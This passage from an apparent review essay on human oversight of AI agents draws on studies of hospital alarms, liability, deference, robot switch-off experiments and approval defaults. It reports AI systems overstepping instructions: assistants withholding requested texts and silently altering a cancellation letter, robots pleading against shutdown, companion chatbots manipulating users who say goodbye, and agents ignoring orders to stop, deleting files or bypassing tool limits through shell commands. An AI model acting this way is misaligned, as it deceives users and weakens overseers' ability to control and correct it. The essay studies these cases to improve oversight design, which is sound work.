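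Late calls are associated with worse outcomes. In the study with the highest rate of delay, 15% of patients whose call came late died in hospital, compared with 8% of the others. Delay may not explain the whole difference, because patients with complicated illnesses may be both harder to recognise as urgent and more likely to die.

### Making it easier to raise the alarm

Clear criteria can make a call personally easier for staff by giving them an answer when somebody asks why they made it. *Mature rapid response system and potentially avoidable cardiopulmonary arrests in hospital* reports that calls "markedly increased" at one hospital after it introduced objective criteria in December 2000. The study had no comparison group, and the rise doesn't show how many of the extra calls were needed.

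Two further comparisons involve the whole rapid response system, not just the criteria. In a large trial cited by Shearer and colleagues, staff had failed to make a warranted call before 44% of cardiac arrests at 11 control hospitals and before 30% at 12 hospitals that had introduced a system. At another hospital, according to Difonzo, delayed calls fell from 40% to 22% after the system had been running for five years. Training, familiarity and a friendlier reception could all have contributed to these improvements, and neither source reports how many needless calls accompanied them.

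How the team responds to a needless call probably matters too. One nurse interviewed by Fitzgerald and colleagues said that hearing "that was okay you called us" had made the next call easier. Others had met with annoyance when they called the wrong team. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non-Technical Skills*, a review of similar interviews, quotes a nurse whose patient had recovered by the time help arrived and who then faced the question "So why'd you call?" A team that responds to false alarms this way raises E for everyone who hears about it.

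Factories and building sites have formal arrangements for the same problem. In the system that Toyota made famous, an assembly worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the fault by the time the car reaches the end of that work station, so many pulls don't interrupt production. Stop-work authority, which is common in construction and the oil industry, gives every worker the right to halt a job that looks unsafe, usually with a promise that nobody will be penalized for a stop made in good faith. The cord mainly lowers C, and the promise is meant to lower E.

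A formal right to stop a job doesn't remove every reason to avoid stopping it. The crew still loses time and may still resent the person who halted the work. The Melbourne hospitals gave ward staff the authority to call, trained junior staff and publicly supported the system, but staff still did not call for 10 of the 23 patients.

### Blame for disagreeing with a machine

An overseer who wrongly overrules an AI system may face more blame than one who makes the same mistake without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The experimenters varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system and whether the system had found the bleeding.

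The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version of the case, but participants sided with the patient most often when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Nearly 75% did so in that version, compared with 56% when the description did not mention AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding.

The AI's correct finding is also evidence that the bleeding was visible, so jurors may have blamed the radiologist more for ignoring a good warning than for disagreeing with a machine. The difference matters for overseers because an agent that proposes to merge records is not warning anyone. An overseer who approves a harmful merge resembles the radiologist who missed the bleeding when the AI missed it too. If a separate monitoring program had flagged the merge, the same overseer would resemble the radiologist who ignored the AI, and fear of blame would be a reason to stop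 the agent.

The same researchers tested a way to reduce the blame, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They gave 282 mock jurors the brain scan case, with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand, without the AI, 53% did, although the patient came to the same harm in both versions. Reducing the blame this way requires a second reading of the scan.

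In the earlier experiment, some participants learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, this information also lowered the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

Fear of blame can also lead to too many interventions. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have reason not to disagree with an AI because doing so "will be used against" them if they are wrong. When the AI reports an abnormality that the radiologist does not see, the safe choice for the radiologist is to order more tests, which means extra appointments and anxiety for the patient.

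In other experiments, the AI recommended a treatment instead of looking for a fault, which is closer to what an agent does when it proposes an action. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed 2,000 American adults a case in which a physician chooses a drug dose after consulting an AI and the patient is then harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with members of the public in the United States and Germany and with German physicians. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision.

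A physician who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives a non-standard one, and judges may object to either. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates the two:

| Judges | Dose given | Rating if the AI had recommended it | Rating if the AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
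| German public | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every row, the physician who went against the AI received the lower rating. The differences are small, mostly less than half a point, and two of the six (the German public on the non-standard dose and the German physicians on the standard one) could easily be due to chance. The American public gave a slightly lower rating even to a physician who overruled the AI to give the standard dose.

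All these cases ended with an injured patient. An overseer who stops an agent at a 5% risk usually causes only a delay, and these experiments did not test how people judge someone who overrules a machine with that result. Participants also judged the cases from written summaries, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

### Putting the employer first

Managers influence both what an overseer loses by stopping an agent and which losses the overseer considers. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on people who oversee AI recommendations at work. In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real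 people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

One group of professionals decided alone. A second received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The experimenters told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were still as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Those working alone favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men.

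The professionals did not follow either system very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following the AI consistently. In a companion paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were too ready to overrule the AI in general, and did so partly to suit their own preferences.

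Another main finding of the 2025 report is that overseers often go along with an AI's bias when it fits their organisation's norms and aims. This finding comes from interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment and two workshops with seven of them. The experiment itself did not test it, because it had no manager, company policy or penalty for overruling the AI. The volunteers generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose perspective they should take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had a procedure to prevent discrimination, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

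Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, or whether it would change a decision. But the attitude reveals a gap in the cost rule, which treats C/L as the company's threshold and L as the whole loss. A rejected applicant bears much of the harm of discrimination, so a company that counts only its own losses will also set its threshold too high. An overseer who has fully adopted the employer's point of view would then let through actions the applicant would want stopped, and would feel no conflict. The same problem arises when an agent exposes customers' home addresses, because most of the harm falls on the customers.

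### Which costs matter with agents?

Restarting after an interruption probably takes more work with an agent than on a hospital ward. Stopping an agent can mean redoing the whole task, as it did for a developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whereas a nurse who calls for help does not undo the treatment already given. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that an automated process should be able to resume after an intervention, unlike after an emergency stop.

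Embarrassment may matter less to someone whose agent is clearing their own inbox. They have no audience and bear the whole loss if the agent deletes their lease, so their interests match those of a well-informed overseer. An employee whose agent is doing work that others are waiting for is more like the nurse.

Agent overseers also get less feedback than nurses who call a rapid response team. The team examines the patient and can tell the nurse that the call was reasonable. If an overseer refuses a command, the harm it would have done never happens, so unless they investigate, they will remember only the delay. After enough refusals, they may start to underestimate p.

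None of the agent experiments described so far varied how hard it was to stop the agent while keeping the danger the same, so they cannot show how many of the recorded unsafe approvals would have been refusals if stopping had been easier or if a false alarm had not been embarrassing.

Checking whether to stop an agent also takes time, and with approval requests this may be a bigger burden than stopping it. The Melbourne staff mostly knew that their patient met the criteria before they decided whether to call. An overseer often has to open a script or look through records to find out whether a request is dangerous. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a check always reveals which. For the worker who bears a fifth of a 100-hour loss and loses half an hour by stopping the agent, each check saves 0.001 × (20 − 0.5) hours on average, or about 70 seconds. A two-minute check is not worth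 the worker's time, although it would save the company about six minutes. If the worker lost no time by stopping the agent, their saving would rise only to 72 seconds, so they would still approve the request unread. Reading it would be worth their time if it showed what the command would do clearly enough to check in half a minute.

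## Do people defer to machines as they defer to other people?

In March 1977 a KLM captain began to take off from Tenerife airport in fog while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other plane was off the runway. The captain insisted that it was, and nobody challenged him further. The planes collided and 583 people died. Safety specialists use the term "authority gradient" for a difference in status that makes junior colleagues reluctant to challenge senior ones, and Tenerife became a standard example.

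Airlines responded with training called crew resource management, which teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. Hospitals later borrowed parts of it, including the two-challenge rule. Under this rule, someone who raises a concern twice without getting a proper answer must take stronger action, such as calling a supervisor.

An agent's overseer has the captain's formal role of giving orders. But an overseer who assumes the agent knows better, or feels rude cutting it off, may behave more like the flight engineer.

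### What speaking-up training changes

Hospital trials suggest that making people feel able to speak up is easier than getting them to do it. A systematic review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) examined 14 programmes for healthcare staff. After one programme, 78% of participants said they were better able to question people in authority. In another, nurses watched videos of senior staff asking them to speak up, and their survey scores rose while those of a comparison group did not. A third showed newly qualified doctors videos of senior physicians describing their own early struggles to be assertive. In one comparison, the doctors' attitudes to challenging seniors were more positive after training, but they did not speak up significantly more in exercises with actors playing patients.

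An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which trainee doctors' behaviour improved and three in which the only improvement was that more people felt able to speak up.

Some programmes did change behaviour, at least in simulations. In one described by O'Donovan and McAuliffe, participants asked more questions and were more assertive during a simulated resuscitation than an untrained group. In another, anaesthetists spoke up more after a workshop, although the researchers had told them they would get opportunities to practise.

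A similar workshop, however, made no significant difference in a randomized experiment. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, put 71 practising anaesthetists through a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, only 25% challenged the fellow anaesthetist, and participants were also less likely to challenge the nurse than the surgeon. Rank can't explain silence towards an equal, so deference to authority is only part of the problem even between people.

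*Maybe I'm not that approachable* argues that this kind of training puts too much responsibility on junior staff and neglects how team leaders keep them silent. One study in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review supports this, finding that anaesthesia teams felt less safe to speak when the person leading a discussion of their work made negative judgements. This is useful for designing agents, because a developer can't train every user to be assertive but can decide how an agent responds when a user challenges it.

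### Following a robot that has made mistakes

In an experiment at Georgia Tech, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the marked exit they had come in by.

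Robinette and colleagues report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. In variations described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), several other volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

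The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, but there are more ordinary explanations. Smoke filled the hallway participants had entered through, so going another way was not obviously foolish. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Every participant had a robot guide, so the results can't show whether people would have followed a human guide less readily.

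The effect also seems to depend on the emergency. The Georgia Tech researchers say that participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes in simulations without a realistic emergency. The influence of people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and the robot's humanlike features was still speculative six years later, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by the same research group.

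### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) asked people to play a code-breaking game with a small talking robot for eight minutes and then switch it off. The instructions warned that this would erase the robot's memory and personality forever. When the order to switch it off came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on.

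All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been agreeable and clever during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. They may have spent some of that time listening to the robot, whose speech slowed as they turned the dial. Each version of the robot had only 8 or 11 participants, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. The robot begged in every version, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the begging.

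Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot's social skills and its objections discourage people from switching it off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the participants, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and said it was scared.

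Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not. Among those who switched it off, the objection increased the average delay from 4.7 to 10.0 seconds. The robot's earlier manner, chatty or businesslike, made no significant difference to how many people left it on.

The main difference between the two experiments is that Bartneck's participants were following an order, while Horstmann's could choose whether to switch the robot off. Leaving it on also had no downside for Horstmann's participants and harmed nobody, so it was hardly a failure of oversight. Some left it on because it had said it did not want to be switched off, but others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing the wrong thing.

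A human's order can easily outweigh a machine's protest. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. When the learner was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human learner. Participants felt sorry for the robot but obeyed the experimenter. An employer's clear instruction to stop an agent when in doubt might similarly outweigh the agent's objections, although neither switch-off experiment directly compared ordering people to switch the machine off with letting them choose.

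### Assistants that resist or quietly change an instruction

A language-model assistant can draw its objections from what the user has said before. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which an assistant's picture of a user, built up over earlier exchanges, overrides what the user is asking for now.

Yang first tested whether models would withhold a text that a user requested. Each of six models spent ten rounds of conversation helping a simulated executive think through an employee's dismissal. The executive then asked for a text that went against the conclusion they had been heading towards, such as an email offering the employee the job back. The models withheld the text in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in 41 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation,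 they wrote all 130 texts.

Yang then tested how people respond, using scripted replies instead of a live model. The 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and wrote a letter with an assistant recommending it to other investors. After the lead investor withdrew $6,000, the participants chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's reply varied:

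| Assistant's reply | Sent the cancellation letter | Sent an altered letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's main reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Reopened the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work together | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
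| Asked whether the participant wanted its view or wanted to proceed | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead, without pointing this out | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

Open resistance cut the share of participants who sent the cancellation letter by 29 to 42 percentage points. Asking whether the participant wanted advice had almost the same effect as the most forceful resistance, so the drop may not be a sign of deference. None of these four replies included a letter, so participants had to repeat their instruction to get one. Some may have given up, and others may have used the pause to reconsider.

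Many participants were also not very committed to cancelling. Even when the assistant wrote the letter immediately, 43.3% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. An overseer who thinks an agent is deleting the wrong files would probably be harder to dissuade from stopping it.

Participants who received the altered letter rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the assistant that simply obeyed. Of the 45 who sent the altered letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Some of them probably sent it because they hadn't noticed the change, not because they deferred to the assistant. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. When the assistant resisted openly, participants at least kept control of the content, because everyone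 who then sent a letter sent the one they had asked for.

### Chatbots that respond to goodbyes with guilt or curiosity

Some companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, already discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. They ran this 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% to 59% by app. The sixth, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies.

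The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, with a slightly different neutral version, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
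|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The plea, the most obvious attempt to cause guilt, kept people chatting for the shortest time of the five manipulative replies. Guilt explained none of the effects. The hint worked through curiosity, while anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. People repeated that they were leaving in 75.4% of these conversations and answered politely in 42.8%.

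Guilt may matter more in a long relationship than after a single chat with a stranger. The hint that aroused curiosity did not need a long relationship, since in a further experiment it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It also didn't make people want to leave the app, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it.

An 80-second delay is harmless when someone is leaving a chat, but it could be serious if an agent kept working, because an agent can delete many files in that time.

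### Blunt users and distrusted algorithms

In ordinary use, people show little sign of treating an assistant as a superior. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. A language model classified 81.5% of users as blunt, meaning that they gave terse, unsoftened commands. It classified 11.6% as neutral, 5.6% as polite, 0.9% as rude and 0.4% as deferential, meaning that they were so apologetic or hesitant that they played down their own authority.

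These figures describe tone, which may have little to do with how people make decisions. Someone who types "fix this" and accepts whatever comes back is blunt but exercises no oversight. The sample also excluded products in which Claude works as an agent, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the labels against the conversations.

Shao and colleagues found that people most often reworked Claude's output to suit their needs, and that the share who used it unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious ones. When a conversation ran into difficulty, users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of cases, and some put pressure on the model after it refused a request. Less reassuringly, users reworked and criticised the output less on the most serious tasks than on the next most serious, and more often just asked for explanations.

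People can also reject a machine's advice too readily. In the 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*, which Yang cites, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment overruled their AI so often that most of them lost money. But Yang also cites research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Neither a general tendency to defer to machines nor one to distrust them would explain both sets of results.

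### When deference is likely to matter

An overseer might defer because stopping the agent feels unkind or rude, or because the agent seems to know better. Worry about being unkind or rude probably matters only in special cases. It clearly affected people in Horstmann's experiment, where the robot pleaded, but an ordinary approval request contains no plea. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, although refusing would have disappointed nobody. An agent also can't damage an overseer's career as a captain can damage a first officer's, though fear of blame from other people remains.

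Apparent expertise could matter more widely. Someone who doesn't understand a command may approve it because the agent has been right so far and they assume it knows what it is doing. None of the agent experiments described above varied how expert the agent seemed while keeping the command the same, so they can't show how many unsafe approvals come from this deference. The evacuation experiment suggests that such deference is strongest when people have little time and no better source of information. An overseer with a deadline and an unfamiliar script may be in a similar position.

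### How an agent should respond to being stopped

An agent should not plead with its overseer or talk about its own feelings when the overseer tries to stop it. Horstmann's experiment supports this fairly directly, since a single plea raised the share of people who left the robot on from 2% to 30%. Developers lose nothing by leaving pleas out, because a plea doesn't indicate whether stopping is a good idea.

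Arguments are harder to rule out because some are useful. An agent may have evidence that stopping now would leave a database half changed, which the overseer would want to know. The agent could pause first and then state the consequence once, without pressing the overseer to continue. Yang's experiment supports avoiding resistance that delays the user's instruction, but it did not test a brief warning from an assistant that had already complied. Yang recommends that assistants disclose any important departure from an instruction separately and get explicit approval for it. Yang would also save questions such as "do you want my view first?" for high-stakes decisions, because asking put participants off about as much as open resistance did.

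The advice that agents should not overstate their confidence has the weakest experimental support. Shao and colleagues warn that people may trust AI systems too much as the systems' answers become more fluent and confident, but did not test this. In tests by Chen and colleagues, detailed descriptions of an assistant's checks made at least one automated overseer more suspicious. Human overseers might become more or less suspicious. The better reason for an agent to report its confidence accurately is that overseers need a realistic estimate of the risk to decide whether to step in.

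None of these experiments tested an agent that invites correction, for example by telling the overseer which of its assumptions is most likely to be wrong. The videos in which senior staff asked nurses to speak up are a rough human equivalent, but they improved only what the nurses reported about themselves. A test with agents would have to include harmless actions as well as harmful ones, because an agent that keeps mentioning its doubts could lead overseers to stop both more often without getting better at telling them apart.

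## How far do default settings decide whether anyone intervenes?

Default settings determine what happens when an overseer doesn't respond or has never changed the settings. If an agent proposes to delete old messages while the overseer is in a meeting, one default determines whether the agent waits or goes ahead. Another sets how closely the software checks the agent's actions at the start of each session.

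Defaults can strongly influence what people end up with. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to be donors when they had to opt out, 42% when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Among new employees, 86% joined a pension plan when enrolment was the default and 50% when it was not.

### Why people keep the default

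*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also take it as a recommendation from whoever set it. It can also serve as a reference point, so that people treat it as something they already have and giving it up feels like a loss. Someone who never changes an agent's settings may be avoiding the effort, trusting the developer's judgement, or treating the current settings as normal.

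People favour an existing option even when switching takes almost no effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and had to pick one of four investments. In other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and moving it would cost next to nothing. Municipal bonds attracted 32% of students when the money was not yet invested, 47% when it was already in the bonds, and 21% when it was in something else. Some of these groups were small, but the pattern held across most of the questions. Pooling them gave this estimate:

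share choosing the existing option = 0.17 + 0.83 × (share choosing it when nothing is in place)

If half of people would choose an option from scratch, about 59% therefore choose it when it is already in place. If only a tenth would choose it from scratch, about 25% do. Unpopular options gain the most. The students were not paid for their answers, but *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with more than 600 people and found the effect again in three, including the one about investments.

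People also tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children. Most people would not vaccinate unless the vaccine was clearly safer than the flu, and on average they would accept only about 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000.

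Doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, so it is hard to tell omission bias, a preference for not acting, from a preference for the status quo. In 1992, Ritov and Baron separated the two with scenarios in which something would change unless a person acted, and people still preferred not to act. An agent that goes ahead unless someone stops it creates the same situation. An overseer may want to keep files the agent is about to delete, and still feel less responsible for letting it delete them than for wrongly stopping it.

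### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68), comparing opt-out with opt-in groups. In yes-or-no decisions, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. The effects varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, ten unclear and two clearly negative.

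Defaults had larger effects in studies where independent raters thought the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The raters' scores for the effort of switching were not related to the size of the effect, but few of the studies had varied how hard it was to switch.

These averages may be too high if researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found signs that large effects were missing, which would raise the average to 0.80. But in a broader body of research, correcting for publication bias lowered the average. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented, and found an average d of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 0.04. *How well do nudges work* counts defaults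 among the nudges that change the structure of a decision. For that group, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Both estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true average is above zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this correction assumes true effects are spread evenly on both sides of the average. Researchers have published few negative results, so under that assumption many more must exist unpublished. A different method, which does not need the assumption, gives an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.60. Because this estimate leaves out the negative results, it is a poor guide to what a new nudge will achieve, but it suggests that many of the reported successes were real. Data Colada,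 a blog about research methods, argues that averages over such different nudges are meaningless with or without a correction.

The 0.68 figure may be too high, but the near-zero average for all nudges is not a good replacement because none of these corrections covers defaults alone. An agent's developer can reasonably expect defaults to matter but can't predict how much.

### Waiting for approval or going ahead unless stopped

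The default determines what happens when the overseer does nothing. In an approval design, the agent can't act until the overseer says yes, whereas in an objection design, it announces an action and goes ahead unless the overseer objects in time.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the overseer looks at 80% of each kind in time. Among those, the overseer lets through 60% of the harmful actions and refuses 2% of the harmless ones. If the overseer makes the same decisions under both designs, the average results are:

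| Design | Harmful actions that run (of 10) | Harmless actions refused (of 990) | Harmless actions left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 4.8 | 15.8 | 198 |
| Objection | 6.8 | 15.8 | 0 |

The approval design prevents two more harms but delays 198 harmless actions, so it is worth using if preventing one harm matters more than avoiding 99 delays. The difference comes entirely from actions the overseer never looked at. If the overseer looked at every action in time, the two designs would give the same result, unless the default also changed the overseer's decisions.

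Omission bias suggests that an approval design might make overseers more careful, because they have to act to cause harm. But an approval request has almost no default for someone sitting in front of it, since refusing takes a click just as approving does, and the work stops until they answer. After dozens of harmless requests, overseers can start approving out of habit and have to make a deliberate decision to refuse. The low refusal rates among Anthropic's testers, especially late in a session, are consistent with this, although they have other possible explanations.

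The software around the agent also has to enforce an approval design. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and ignored an order to stop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 reports and found 56 in which an agent had not followed its instructions. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working context when the software shortened a long session. The user may then believe that not responding will block an action, when it will actually let the action proceed.

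### How users leave approval mode

Many users do not keep the approval default. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without an approval request. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

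These figures fit the effort-based explanation of default effects, though they may seem to contradict the research on defaults. Keeping a pension default requires no further action, but keeping an approval default means answering every request. If an answer takes five seconds and changing the setting takes a minute, the change makes up for the time it took after 12 requests. The ordinary default effect then helps keep the new setting in place, since the agent no longer interrupts the user and nothing reminds them to change it back.

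One user in the file-damage analysis turned off deletion protection in the coding agent Cursor so that it could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had presumably meant to turn the protection off for only that one job, but it stayed off afterwards.

In the versions the analysis examined, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked for approval by default before their built-in tools changed a project file, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Even a strict default could have gaps, because in 77 of the reports agents could use shell commands to get around limits on the built-in tools, for example by printing the contents of a forbidden file.

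The reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026, can't show how much the choice of default matters. The 80 reports mentioned earlier, in which users had let the agent act without asking, make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began with checks bypassed. Comparing these percentages can't show whether bypassing the checks is safe, because the reports cover 13 products and people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

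Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% described permanent loss. A default that permits an action until someone objects is much riskier when objecting afterwards can't restore the files.

### Approvals that cover only similar actions

A user who is tired of approval requests can often only keep answering them or approve a whole tool permanently. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested a third choice with a system called ConLeash. It lets the user approve an action together with similar later ones, within limits on which data the agent may use, how sensitive the data may be, where the agent may send it, and what the action may do. For example, someone who lets an agent search a folder of sales documents will not get another request for that folder, but will get one if the agent tries to search their whole home directory.

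Sixteen people used ConLeash for some tasks and ordinary tool-wide permissions for others. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary permissions. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions through because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

Lasting approvals are safer when they are narrow, but the results do not show that people refused harmful actions more often. Li and colleagues measured which kind of approval people chose but did not report how often they refused actions that went beyond the limits. Before the experiment, only three of the 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully. If the others approved the new requests without reading them carefully, the limits would have produced more requests without preventing much harm.

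In a separate test on records of 50 real work sessions, 291 actions went beyond what the user had approved, by the researchers' own definition. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while a permanent approval for the whole tool would have let all 291 through. Many of these actions may have been harmless. ConLeash also uses a language model to work out what each action would do, which took 4.7 seconds per action, although Li and colleagues expect preparing the answers in advance to remove most of this delay.

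### Rules written before the agent starts

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people protect themselves better by setting their own rules in advance. The experiment had 113 participants in three groups. One group, described earlier, had to allow or deny every action. A second group supervised the same simulated day with an automated reviewer, which allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant.

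The third group first set four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For each rule, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never", and no option was preselected. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
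|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
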